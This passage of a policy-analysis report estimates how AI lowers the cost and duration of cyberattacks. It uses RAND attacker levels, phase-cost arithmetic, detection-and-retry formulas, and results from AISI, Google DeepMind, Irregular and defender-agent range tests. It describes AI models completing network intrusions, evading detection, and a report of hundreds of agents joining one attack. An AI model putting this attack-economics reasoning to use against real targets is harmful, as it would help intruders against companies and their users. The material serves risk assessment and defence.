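Later models did much better. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini 2.5 models solved six of the 12 hard challenges and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11. In two of the 11, Gemini 3 Pro found an unintended shortcut, but experts who read the records concluded that it could probably have solved both as intended.

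These counts are hard to convert into costs because Google DeepMind made between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. A model that succeeds 1 percent of the time has an 87 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts. An attacker using that model would need 100 attempts on average for each success, and might have to check every one. An analyst needs the success rate per attempt to calculate the running cost of a phase.

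Google DeepMind expected the original challenges to become too easy for models, so it built 13 harder ones, each a complete attack with several stages. Gemini 3 Pro finished none of them. A model that solves 11 of the 12 earlier hard challenges would complete a four-stage attack about 71 percent of the time, or about nine of the 13, if the stages were independent and as easy as those earlier challenges. The gap is partly because the new challenges are harder and more realistic, but the result still shows that high scores on separate phases don't guarantee a complete attack.

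It dates from November 2025 and provides little information about today's strongest models. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had completed AISI's corporate range. Google has published less about its next model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, notes that the model card only summarizes the safety tests and reports no new "alert thresholds", the scores that warn of a possible dangerous capability.

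Companies still have to decide how large a saving justifies new safeguards. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges that setting these thresholds can be difficult. Companies must also weigh the benefits for defenders, who can use the same AI skills. For example, if AI makes finding flaws ten times cheaper, a software company can also search its own code at the lower price.

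### The missing prices and the links between phases

Google DeepMind has collected the kind of cost data that a phase-by-phase conversion needs. For its Gemini 3 Pro assessment, it studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the past 15 years, including ransomware, espionage and attacks on critical infrastructure. One or two experts per attack estimated what each phase had cost and how much of it AI could foreseeably automate. The company used these estimates to interpret its test results but did not publish the estimates, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation.

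An error in these estimates changes the apparent benefit of AI, even if the AI and its test score stay the same. In the invented attack, suppose the 60-unit phase actually cost 30 units, for a total of 70. A tenfold saving on that phase would then cut the total by 39 percent. If the phase cost 90 units, for a total of 130, the same tenfold saving would cut the total by 62 percent. With only one or two experts per attack, an error of this size would be hard to notice.

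Better records may not be available for every phase. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* notes that investigations of digital attacks usually begin at entry, because reconnaissance and preparation may leave almost no traces. The costs of the early phases are therefore probably the least certain.

Adding up phase costs also assumes that a saving in one phase doesn't affect the others. Suppose defenders catch the attacker in the third phase half the time, forcing the attacker to start again. On average, the attacker goes through the first three phases twice and the last phase once, at a cost of 2 × (10 + 60 + 20) + 10, or 190 units. If AI makes the second phase ten times cheaper, the average cost falls to 82 units.

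But the AI's work might be easier to detect. If the attacker now gets past the third phase only a quarter of the time, the first three phases take four tries on average, and the attack costs 4 × (10 + 6 + 20) + 10, or 154 units. That is only 19 percent cheaper than before, not 57 percent. A test of the second phase alone would show the same tenfold saving in both cases.

Links between phases can also help the attacker. Thorough reconnaissance might reveal an old, unpatched server that takes almost no effort to exploit, so a test of reconnaissance alone would understate the saving. An evaluator can detect such effects by testing some phases together as well as separately. Even then, the costs leave out time the attacker spends waiting between phases.

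### When one phase needs a rare expert

A cheaper phase can matter more than its share of the cost if it needs people who are hard to find. Irregular's 2026 post *Offense at Scale* argues that early evaluations put too much emphasis on whether a model could complete a whole attack by itself. A human can direct the operation and use the model only for the steps that require a specialist, so attacks could become much cheaper before AI can run them alone.

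The argument depends on what Irregular calls attacker scarcity, the shortage of skilled people that Zhuo and colleagues also describe. A software company with 50 employees faces little risk of an expert attack, even if its defenses are weak, because the experts have more valuable targets. If AI does the specialists' work, such companies can no longer rely on being too unimportant to attack.

The invented attack shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose each unit is an hour, and only a specialist can do the 60-hour phase, while ordinary hackers do the other 40 hours. A group with 1,200 specialist hours a year can attack 20 targets. If AI cuts the specialist's part to six hours, the group has enough specialist time for 200 targets, ten times as many, even though the total labor per target falls by a factor of only 2.2, from 100 hours to 46.

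The group would also need 8,000 hours from its ordinary hackers, up from 800. If it can't find more of these hackers, it will still attack only 20 targets a year and will have specialist time to spare. Irregular's conclusion therefore depends on whether specialist time currently limits the number of attacks. That is plausible for attacks that require new exploits, but less plausible for phishing or attacks with stolen passwords, which need little rare expertise.

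The post provides little evidence on this point. Its one detailed example is "Spell Bound", an expert-level task from Irregular's own tests in which the model must find a flaw in an unusual digital signature scheme and forge signatures. Irregular believes tasks like this separated models from real experts until recently. But the post doesn't report what a solution costs, how often models succeed, or whether attackers have begun to pursue smaller targets. Irregular also sells AI security evaluations, so it has a commercial interest in persuading developers to test these steps.

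Irregular also argues that cheaper attacks favor the attacker, who can choose the weakest point while the defender has to protect everything. It acknowledges that the same models help defenders, and recommends using AI to check systems continuously and catch risky changes early. How many more attacks will succeed also depends on defenses, which may improve as attack costs fall.

### From cheaper phases to more attacks

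An attacker with 1,000 units to spend can afford ten attacks at 100 units each, or 21 at 46 units. The attacker might also keep to ten and save the money, and people who could not attack before might start. Quantitative risk models, such as those of Murray and colleagues, estimate these responses. In a simple form:

expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

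Suppose 100 attackers each make four attempts a year, 5 percent of attempts succeed, and each success does $500,000 of damage. The expected harm is $10 million a year. If AI raises the number of attackers to 120, the attempts per attacker to six and the chance of success to 6 percent, the expected harm more than doubles to $21.6 million, even though none of the three inputs grows by more than half.

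Experts use benchmark results to estimate a range for each input. A computer then repeatedly draws one value from each range and multiplies the values together, producing a range for the harm.

Multiplying the three inputs makes the range of possible harm much wider than the range of any one input. The harm could be anywhere from $10 million, if AI leaves the inputs unchanged, to $90 million, if it raises the attackers to 200, the attempts to 12 and the chance of success to 7.5 percent. A simulation that draws each input independently rarely produces values near $90 million. But the inputs may well rise together, because a model that makes attacks easier could attract more attackers and also help them succeed. Independent draws would then understate the chance of the highest values.

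No benchmark measures how many people will become attackers or how often they will try, but phase costs can provide a partial check on expert estimates of the number of attempts. If AI lowers the cost of an attack from 100 units to 46, a fixed budget pays for at most 2.2 times as many attempts. An expert who expects three times as many must also expect attackers to spend more, perhaps because they reinvest what they steal.

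### Six attributes instead of one scale

Phase costs also depend on who is attacking, and RAND's single scale describes attackers only roughly. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project by James Zhang at Tsinghua University, rates attackers separately on six attributes, some taken from RAND's definitions. Infrastructure has four tiers and the other five attributes have five each, which allows 12,500 profiles.

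Zhang's example of a cyber attacker is a criminal group of five people who want a quick profit. The table gives the group's ratings. Its last column, which is not part of the taxonomy, illustrates what would change if the group gained a model that could complete an intrusion like the one in AISI's corporate range.

| Attribute | The group's rating | What the model changes |
|---|---|---|
| Technical skill with AI | Builds tools and workflows around models | Little, but this skill affects how much the group gets out of the model |
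| Prior knowledge of hacking | Knows the concepts and can follow instructions | The most, because the model supplies missing knowledge and carries out steps |
| Organization | About 4 to 12 people with an informal leader | More work in parallel, but no new leadership or division of roles |
| Infrastructure | Purpose-built and under the group's control | Nothing directly |
| Money | $50,000 to $1 million | No extra funds, but the same money buys more work |
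| Duration | One day to one week | More work fits into the same week |

On RAND's scale, the group's money and five members point to OC3, but its week of work points to OC1, a mismatch that a single level would hide. The profile also shows that the model mainly addresses the group's lack of knowledge, so Zhang recommends testing whether AI speeds up research on targets and lowers the expertise that specific attacks require. A state agency with the same model would already have the knowledge and would benefit mostly from doing more work at once.

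Analysts can still disagree about the ratings. Zhang describes the group's infrastructure as rented, but he assigns it to a tier that requires the attacker to own and control it. The duration tiers also rest on weak data. Zhang based them on how long terrorist attacks took to plan and how long intruders stayed in a network before detection (a median of 14 days in 2025). Neither measures a whole hacking campaign, and he treats both only as rough guides.

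Six ratings also don't rank attackers. A group with more knowledge and less money than another is not clearly stronger or weaker, so a developer choosing between SL3 and SL4 still has to combine the ratings somehow. The profile is more useful for deciding whose costs to estimate. If the 60-unit phase in the invented attack cost a team of specialists only 15 units, their whole attack would cost 55. Cutting the cost of that phase to a tenth would then make the attack 25 percent cheaper for the specialists, compared with 54 percent for the less experienced group.

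## Can many short AI tasks add up to a team's long campaign?

Ten people working for six months supply 9,600 hours of labor, and so do 1,200 people working for one eight-hour day. The ten-person team matches RAND's description of an OC3 operation. The 1,200 people would struggle to do the same work, because many steps in a campaign can't begin until earlier ones have finished, and some can't begin until the target does something.

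The volume reading of a test result, which counts 480 successful 20-hour intrusions as 9,600 hours, has the same weakness. If the intrusions hit 480 separate companies, 480 copies of a model can work at once and finish at about the same time. But if each task needs the result of the one before and takes the model ten hours, the 480 tasks take 200 days of nonstop work, and extra copies don't shorten that.

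### Brooks's argument about person-months

Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of an operating system at IBM in the 1960s, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that people and months are interchangeable only if workers can divide a task without having to communicate, as they can when they pick cotton. Adding workers doesn't speed up a task whose steps have a fixed order. Brooks's example is pregnancy, which takes nine months however many women are assigned to it. Other tasks can be divided, but the workers have to spend time training newcomers and keeping each other informed. He concluded that adding people to a late software project makes it later.

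The effort of training newcomers grows in proportion to their number, but the number of pairs who may need to talk grows much faster. A team of n people has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for the ten people in OC3, 4,950 for the 100 in OC4 and 499,500 for the 1,000 in OC5.

Suppose each member of a team spends one minute of every hour keeping up with each colleague. In a team of ten, everyone loses nine minutes an hour, and the team does the work of 8.5 people. A team of 30 does the work of 15.5 people, and a team of 50 does the work of about nine. At 61 people, nobody has time left to hack. Real organizations avoid this by appointing managers and forming groups that rarely need to talk to each other, but that works only if the campaign divides into fairly separate parts.

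Only some hacking work can be done in parallel. A hundred people can search a hundred machines for stored passwords at once. But if the next machine accepts only one of those passwords, nobody can enter it until someone finds the right one. Dean's forecast treated 250 hackers working for a day as equivalent to ten working for 200 hours. That might be roughly true for the password search, but not for a long chain of steps that each depend on the one before.

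### The limit on speed-up

The serial time of a campaign is the part of its duration that more workers or faster work can't shorten. If a campaign originally takes T days, a fraction s of that time is serial, and the attacker does everything else k times faster, then:

new duration = T × (s + (1 − s)/k)

This is Amdahl's law again, applied to time instead of cost. However large k becomes, the duration can't fall below s × T. A 180-day campaign with s = 0.3 still takes 54 days, even if AI does all the other work instantly. The table shows how the limit changes with s.

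| Serial fraction | Other work 2 times faster | Other work 10 times faster | Other work instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99 days | 34 days | 18 days |
| 0.3 | 117 days | 67 days | 54 days |
| 0.6 | 144 days | 115 days | 108 days |

As with costs, most of the saving comes from the initial speed-up. With s = 0.3, a tenfold speed-up saves the attacker 113 of a possible 126 days.

Attackers wait for several reasons. An attacker who sends a deceptive email has to wait for someone to open it. One who has altered a software update has to wait until the target installs it, perhaps in a monthly maintenance window. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), an overview of the security firm Mandiant's investigations, describes intruders who capture passwords as they cross the network, which works only once somebody logs in. A spy who wants next month's negotiating position has to wait until the target has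 decided on it.

An intruder may also slow down deliberately. They might copy a large database a little every day so that it looks like normal traffic, since copying it all in one night could set off an alarm. Evidence can also disappear while the intruder waits. Companies commonly keep network logs for 90 days, and Kutscher notes that if they discover an intrusion later than that, they may be unable to tell how the intruder got in.

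*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) lists "Attack takes time" among nine arguments that the defender has the advantage. It also considers the claim that cyber conflict moves at network speed tactically but more slowly at the operational and strategic levels. A model that completes each technical step in minutes speeds up the tactical level most.

### How long intruders stay

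Dwell time, which is how long intruders are in a network before anyone discovers them, gives some idea of how long real intrusions last. In the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, the median was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. For espionage, it was 122 days. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives an average of 393 days for cases involving BRICKSTORM, a backdoor hidden on network equipment that ordinary security software doesn't monitor.

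Dwell time is a poor estimate of serial time because much of it isn't necessary for the attack. Dwell time ends when someone discovers the intruder, who may have reached the goal months earlier and stayed to collect more. The intruder may also be idle for some of that time, for instance because a criminal group has broken into more companies than it can steal from at once. Ransomware groups often end dwell time themselves by demanding payment, and in 44 percent of Mandiant's ransomware cases, the victim first learned of the intrusion from the attacker.

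Dwell time also leaves out work done before entry, such as researching the target and developing tools, and the data can't include intruders nobody has found. A 122-day median therefore doesn't show whether an espionage campaign needs 122 days, fewer, or more.

Some waiting also disappears when attackers organize their work better. In many criminal attacks, one group breaks in and a second group takes over. Kutscher reports that the median time between the break-in and the hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group now often installs the second group's preferred tools during the initial infection, instead of selling the access later. Mandiant doesn't credit AI with this change. The eight hours in 2022 were therefore not serial time, since better coordination could remove nearly all of them.

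A shorter campaign also gives defenders less time to notice it. The estimates here assume that the whole campaign takes place inside the network and that discovery is equally likely on each day. With a median of 122 days until discovery, an intruder has a 36 percent chance of going unnoticed for 180 days and a 74 percent chance of going unnoticed for 54 days. With a median of 14 days, the chance of going unnoticed for 54 days is only 7 percent. But an intruder who does more each day may also be easier to notice, which would cancel some of the gain.

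### Retries and detection

An attack with more steps is also more likely to fail. If an attack has ten steps, each with an 80 percent chance of success, and the attacker gets one try at each, the whole attack succeeds 11 percent of the time (0.8^10). With up to three tries per step, the chance of completing each step rises to 99.2 percent (1 − 0.2^3), and the chance of completing all ten rises to 92 percent. This assumes that the tries are independent, which they often aren't, because models tend to fail repeatedly on the same tasks.

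Retries explain how a model that often makes mistakes can still finish a long attack on an undefended range. In a real network, a failed attempt can trigger an alert. Let p be the chance that one attempt at a step succeeds, and d the chance that defenders detect a failed attempt and end the operation. An attempt fails without detection with probability (1 − p)(1 − d), and the attacker can then try again. If q is the chance of eventually completing the step, then q = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)q, which gives:

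q = p / (1 − (1 − p)(1 − d))

The table shows the chance of completing a whole attack if the attacker can keep trying until detection.

| Chance that a failure ends the operation | 10 steps, p = 80% | 10 steps, p = 95% | 30 steps, p = 80% | 30 steps, p = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 78% | 95% | 48% | 85% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 77% | 3% | 46% |
| 1 | 11% | 60% | 0.1% | 21% |

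On an undefended range, d is zero, and a patient attacker with p = 80% eventually does as well as one with p = 95%. At d = 0.5, the more reliable attacker completes 30 steps about 16 times as often. A test without defenders can therefore fail to show the difference in reliability that matters most in a long campaign.

The formula favors the attacker because it assumes that only failures can lead to detection. If defenders also notice 5 percent of successful steps, the chance of completing ten steps at p = 80% and d = 0.1 falls from 78 to 47 percent.

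Detection matters much less to attackers who don't care which company they break into. With a 31 percent chance of success per company, attacking 100 similar companies produces 31 break-ins on average, if the companies don't warn each other. A spy who wants one particular company's secrets has a 69 percent chance of failing, and the company will be more alert afterward. So many short AI tasks can add up to a large criminal business more easily than to one long operation against a chosen target.

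### Tests against defenders

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez et al., 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 as an attacker on simulated networks, first without opposition and then against AI defenders that could watch logs, block traffic, stop programs and change passwords. On two of the networks, the attacker had 60 minutes to capture "flags", pieces of text stored on the target machines. The defense consisted of one AI on a single important machine, one on every machine, or one that controlled all the machines. The table gives the flags captured when Opus 4.6 was also the defender.

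| Defense | Network with 6 machines | Network with 30 machines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One defender on a single machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30, depending on the machine |
| One defender on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One defender controlling all machines | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

Guarding a single machine hardly helped, because the attacker bypassed it through other machines with the same flaw. The attacker's success was still 60 to 70 percent in these tests, above the range of 0 to 55 percent that the researchers give in their summary for attacks against defenders. The defenders that covered the whole network stopped the attacker completely, and a single defender that controlled all 30 machines cost $1.31 to run.

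That defense would be hard to copy in a real company. On the larger network, the defenders set the machines' firewalls to reject traffic by default, which made every server unreachable. This keeps intruders out, but a company's customers and employees need to reach its servers. The 60-minute limit also favored the defense, since a real intruder could wait for the company to restore its services and then try again.

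Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran longer tests on two more realistic networks from the company CYBER RANGES, where the defender got a 30-minute head start and administrator passwords. On a network modeled on military intelligence work, the attacker gained control of all 16 machines when unopposed and none when Opus 4.6 defended. On an ordinary company network, the attacker gained control of 45 percent fewer machines with a defender present than without one, and progressed about three times more slowly.

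In another test on the company network, a smaller model detected the attacker ten times sooner than Opus 4.6 had, but failed to replace the stolen passwords and locked itself out. The attacker still took over 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender. So d in the formula must be the chance that defenders both notice a failure and respond effectively.

The study supports the claim that defenders can sharply reduce an AI attacker's success, but its numbers are less reliable. It gives only one result for each pairing of a defense and a network, so the difference between 18 and 20 flags could be due to chance. Most of the researchers also work for Alias Robotics, the company behind CAI, or for CYBER RANGES.

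### A hardened network without a security team

Stronger models have since completed a harder range that had automated defenses but no human defenders. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with stronger security controls than AISI's earlier ranges and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs, which is compatible with a true success rate of about 74 to 100 percent. GPT-6 Astra completed all 11 of its uninterrupted runs, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol completed none.

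According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the network ran endpoint protection, which is software that blocks or reports suspicious activity on each machine, but nobody was there to investigate an alert or expel the intruder. A configuration error also let the models reach internal systems they should have had to break into first. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the network's design, cautions that the results provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

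Other tests suggest that staying hidden is a relative weakness. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded in 100 percent of attempts at narrow tasks in network attack and in finding and exploiting flaws, but in only 52 percent at narrow tasks that required evading detection. That was almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51 percent. GPT-6 Astra improved much more on Irregular's multi-stage scenarios, which require chaining steps together, averaging 59 percent compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's 27 percent.

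A model that succeeded at each of ten steps 95 percent of the time, without retries, would score about 60 percent on the scenarios. This is only an illustration, because Irregular doesn't report success rates for individual steps.

### What copies of a model can do that people can't

Brooks was writing about people, and some of the overhead he described is much smaller for AI. An attacker can start a hundred copies of a model without recruiting anyone, and each copy begins with the same training. The copies also run overnight, and using them avoids losing team members halfway through a campaign.

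They can also share information cheaply. Suppose each of 1,000 agents writes a 1,000-token report every hour and reads everyone else's. In total they would read about a billion tokens an hour, which costs $200 an hour at the earlier price of 20 cents per million. A thousand people couldn't keep up, because each would need more than 16 hours to read one hour's 999 reports at one minute each.

Agents may coordinate poorly even if exchanging messages costs little. Each agent would have to find the few reports relevant to its step in about a million tokens of text. If one agent wrongly reported that a password worked, hundreds of others could waste time on it. Copies of one model also tend to have the same knowledge gaps, while ten professionals with different backgrounds may notice each other's mistakes.

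AI may also shorten serial work, if it consists of thinking and typing rather than waiting for the target. On Zero Energy, the median run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours, so the newer model completed the whole chain of steps almost three times as fast. This kind of progress raises k in the duration formula, even for steps that have to happen in order.

Running several copies at once could save more time. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the fastest of the 12 runs took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. An attacker who started 12 copies at once and stopped them all when the first one finished could expect a similar time for roughly $600. The median run cost $168, so the attacker would pay about 3.6 times as much to finish almost three times as fast.

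A race works best where defenders can't observe it, for example when the copies look for a flaw in software that the attacker has downloaded. On the target's own network, each extra copy adds to the risk of detection. If each copy has an independent 10 percent chance of alerting the defenders, there is a 72 percent chance that at least one of 12 copies will alert them.

An attacker can shorten some waits in the same way. If one employee takes ten days on average to answer a deceptive email, the first answer from 20 such employees might come after half a day, assuming that they respond independently and are equally likely to answer at any time. But someone is also more likely to report the email if 20 employees receive it. A model that finds a new exploit might remove the wait, since the attacker would no longer need anyone's password. The serial fraction depends on the attacker's route, and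 the 54-day limit in the earlier example holds only if AI doesn't open a quicker route.

### Evidence on coordination among agents

In direct comparisons, groups of agents gain less over a single agent than these advantages suggest. Before their tests with defenders, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 about eight hours on a training network with 15 machines and 27 flags. Working alone, it captured 14 flags. It captured 14 again when it could start additional agents that worked separately, and 19 when the agents could also communicate. However, the researchers found that the communicating agents had looked up published solutions, and they could verify only 14 of the 19 flags.

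The older Claude Opus 4.5 captured eight flags alone and six with additional agents. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the eight came from the best of ten runs, and technical faults had cut most of those runs short. The researchers concluded that the choice of model mattered most and that a team had no verified advantage. Eight hours on one network may be too short a test to show one, particularly if most of the flags lay along a single chain.

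Much larger groups of AI agents can act together outside such controlled comparisons. METR reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined one attack. Recruiting hundreds of agents doesn't take the months that a human organization of that size would need. The count doesn't measure how much each agent contributed or how many repeated each other's work, so treating the 700 agents as equivalent to 700 hackers would be a mistake.

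It also provides no evidence that agents could sustain an operation for months. The target's staff change passwords, replace machines and install updates, so the agents may lose access they gained weeks earlier. They would have to notice the loss, regain access without raising an alarm and remember what they had already learned. Tests have covered only a small part of such a period. Even GPT-6 Astra's median of 42.6 hours on Zero Energy is about 1 percent of a 180-day campaign.

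## What do hours and dollars leave out?

RAND's attacker levels include infrastructure, access and state resources as well as hours and budget. For example, OC2 attackers have personal infrastructure, OC4 attackers have legal cover, and OC5 operations have access they developed over decades. Converting a test result into hours and dollars leaves these out, so attackers with the same hours and budget can differ greatly in what they can do.

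An employee who spends a 40-hour week and no money copying files fits OC1 by labor and budget, but RAND places insiders in OC3, alongside ten-person syndicates. Only the employee's access can explain why someone using so little labor and money is so hard to stop.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that one knowledgeable employee can be all a thief needs to obtain an algorithmic insight, since a brief conversation may be enough to pass on a valuable technique. An AI model gives an outsider more hours of hacking but doesn't make them an employee. However, AI can widen the access of someone who already works at the company. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an internal coding assistant with broad access to the code might show restricted material to staff who aren't authorized to see it.

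### What one more attack costs

Analysts often estimate an attack's cost to judge whether an attacker could carry it out. RAND gives the example of an estimate that an exploit for the Chrome browser costs $500,000 to buy or develop. It warns that such estimates mislead when the attacker is a state, because a state's marginal cost (the extra cost of one more attack) is much lower than the full cost. States routinely develop and maintain tools that they can use many times.

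Suppose a state spends $5 million on a set of hacking tools and uses it in 50 operations. The tools add $100,000 to the average cost per operation, but a newcomer has to pay the full $5 million before its first operation. In the table, each operation also costs $200,000 in staff time and other direct expenses. All the figures are invented.

| What the analyst counts | Cost of one operation | Lowest level whose budget covers it |
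|---|---|---|
| A newcomer's first operation, with the whole toolset | $5.2 million | OC4 |
| The state's average over 50 operations | $300,000 | OC3 |
| One more operation with tools the state already has | $200,000 | OC3 |

A state that already has the toolset could attack 26 companies for $5.2 million, so a company that prices this attack at that sum might underestimate how many attackers would pay for it. The state's advantage depends on how long the tools last. If defenders learn to detect them after ten operations, the tools add $500,000 to the cost of each operation.

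AI could help newcomers more than established states if it makes tools cheaper to develop. If the toolset cost $500,000 instead of $5 million, the newcomer's first operation would cost $700,000, an 87 percent saving that brings it within OC3's budget. The state's average cost would fall by only 30 percent, to $210,000. This assumes that a model can do all the work that the original $5 million paid for. If half of that money went to test equipment and access, and AI cut only the other half tenfold, the newcomer's first operation would cost $2.95 million, which is still in OC4.

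Real spending on tools can be much larger. DeSombre Bernsen and Bratus's *From Chaos to Capability* reports on a meeting of thirty experts at Dartmouth College in October 2025. It cites a fiscal year 2025 budget of $160.75 million for "cyber weapon payloads" at US Cyber Command, the military's hacking organization. Spread over 100 operations, that budget would add about $1.6 million to the cost of each, well within OC4's $10 million. But a newcomer with $10 million could pay for only 6 percent of that year's program.

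### Attack routes that need more than hacking

In its text, RAND counts eight of its 38 attack routes as likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. Nine routes in the table of expert scores fit that description, perhaps because the text leaves out military takeover, the only route that scores above 1 for OC5 alone. The table groups all nine, with the scores for OC4 and OC5 in brackets.

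| Kind of route | Routes |
|---|---|
| Physical entry or force | Evading physical access controls (3, 5); armed break-in (2, 4); defeating the physical protection of hardware (2, 3); military takeover (1, 2) |
| People and organizations | Placing a candidate in a job (3, 5); using leverage over the organization (3, 5) |
| Technical methods | Reading signals that leak from equipment (2, 3); extracting a model (2, 3); intentional backdoors in the access control system (2, 2) |

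Most of these routes need someone at the target's site, someone on its staff, or power over the organization. Model extraction, which reconstructs a model from its responses, is probably the route AI could help with most from a distance. It is also the only one of the nine that RAND marks as an attack whose nature could change very rapidly.

A score of 1, "likely infeasible," covers any chance of success up to 20 percent for one operation against an average technology company with basic security. At 10 percent, a group that attacked ten such companies would have a 65 percent chance of at least one success, if the attempts were independent. The scores also reflect whether the attacker would accept the cost and risk. For example, a ransomware group may be able to hire armed men to storm a data center but be unwilling to do it.

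The number of available routes in RAND's scores grows fastest between OC2 and OC3. Ten routes score above 1 for OC1, 15 for OC2, 29 for OC3, 37 for OC4 and all 38 for OC5. The 14 routes added at OC3 include bribery and extortion, which both rise from a score of 1 to 4. Labor and money also grow a great deal at this step, so the counts alone can't separate their effect from the effect of access.

The scores for how likely an attacker is to get direct physical access to sensitive systems give a better indication. OC3 and OC4 both score 3, although OC4 is a hundred professionals with state backing and has ten times OC3's staff and budget. RAND scored each level by its best attacker for the route, which at OC3 is presumably the insider, an employee who already has physical access.

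The experts disagreed most about many of the routes that money and labor cover least, including physical access, supply chains and human intelligence (getting information or help from people). They also agreed less about OC4 and OC5 than about weaker attackers. A one-point change in any of these scores would not be surprising.

An attacker may not need the rarer routes. Even OC1 has a 40 to 60 percent chance of success (a score of 3) when deceiving staff, using exposed passwords or attacking unpatched software. Infrastructure, access and state resources therefore matter most against a target that has closed these ordinary routes, as a developer with SL4 or SL5 protection should have.

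### What a hacking organization needs besides hackers

*Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought* (Smeets, 2022) divides the needs of a military hacking organization into people, exploits, tools, infrastructure, and organizational structure. The people include lawyers, linguists, strategists, and analysts who can predict how the target's staff will react. Tests of AI hacking mostly measure how well AI finds flaws and operates tools. A language model can also translate or draft an analysis, so AI might do some of the other work, but a score on a hacking task doesn't show that it can.

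Smeets also distinguishes between two kinds of infrastructure. Control infrastructure, such as servers and web domains, runs a particular operation, and attackers generally abandon it if the operation fails. Attackers rarely throw away preparatory infrastructure, which includes training networks and databases of possible targets. Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, keeps a database of network engineers' computers around the world, because those engineers can reach large amounts of other people's data. A newcomer without such a database has to spend time finding useful machines.

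Staff and money also don't guarantee that an organization can carry out cyber operations. More than 40 states have publicly set up military cyber commands, but relatively few conduct operations intended to disrupt their targets. In Hear This Idea's *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons*, Smeets cites legal limits as one reason. In Germany and the Netherlands, such a command needs a mandate from parliament and can't operate in peacetime, which makes it hard to recruit, train and keep good people. It might have enough staff to match OC4's labor but have little practice and no access to any target.

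### Stuxnet: a case where code was only part of the cost

Stuxnet, malicious software that destroyed centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear plant, shows how much an operation can need besides code. The United States and Israel allegedly led the operation. According to Smeets, they mapped the plant and rebuilt its equipment for tests, using centrifuges from Gaddafi's Libya. The team needed nuclear scientists as well as hackers. A Dutch agent posing as a mechanic helped gather information about the centrifuges, and the attackers used it to update and install the software.

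An expert-hour label for writing Stuxnet's code would leave out the centrifuges and the agent. A full dollar estimate could include both, but a newcomer still would not learn from it how to get a trusted person into the plant.

Slayton's *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* compares Stuxnet's costs and benefits for both sides and argues that an operation's value matters as well as its cost. A policy brief on the article from Harvard's Belfer Center concludes that Stuxnet likely cost the offense more than the defense and was relatively ineffective, which contradicts the common view that hacking is cheap and defense expensive. The attackers may still have spent their money well, because a state may pay a great deal for an alternative to war. Smeets describes having such an alternative as part of Stuxnet's appeal to President Obama.

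Stuxnet is a weak guide to the cost of stealing data. Slayton finds that attackers lose some of their advantage when they target physical infrastructure instead of information networks, and stealing model weights doesn't require damaging machinery. Slayton also stresses organizational skill, which hours don't measure, though a well-run group can do more with the same staff. Lohn reviews the literature and finds that scholars appear to lean toward the view that hacking favors attackers but have reached no consensus.

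### Stocks of unknown flaws

States can also stockpile exploits for unknown flaws, or zero-days. A group that can find and exploit one zero-day may still lack a large stock. RAND's experts gave OC3 a score of 4 for finding and exploiting individual zero-days but only 2 for access to them at scale, where OC4 scored 4 and OC5 scored 5.

How useful a stock is depends on how long its flaws stay secret. For RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart studied about 200 zero-days from 2002 to 2016 and found that the average flaw lasted 6.9 years before public disclosure. The Intercept (2017) reports that about a quarter of the exploits lasted less than 18 months and another quarter lasted a decade or longer. Ablon and Bogart found no pattern that predicted which would last.

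Rivals also rarely find the same flaws. According to CyberScoop, other people had discovered about 5.7 percent of a given stock of flaws after a year and 40 percent after 14 years. An exploit saved for next year should therefore usually stay secret, although a software update could still make it useless.

If an organization finds new flaws at a constant rate, its stock eventually equals the number it finds per year times their average life. An agency that has found seven a year for decades would have about 48 (7 × 6.9 years). A newcomer working at the same rate would have at most seven after its first year. Both put in the same labor each year, but the agency has almost seven times as many flaws to use.

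A stockpile of exploits may be the easiest for AI to replace of all the resources that states took years to accumulate. Threatpost reports that most of the exploits in the study took less than a month to develop. At 160 hours, or one month of work, per exploit, 48 exploits would take 7,680 hours, which is within OC3's labor budget. That total excludes the time needed to find the flaws, which could be much longer.

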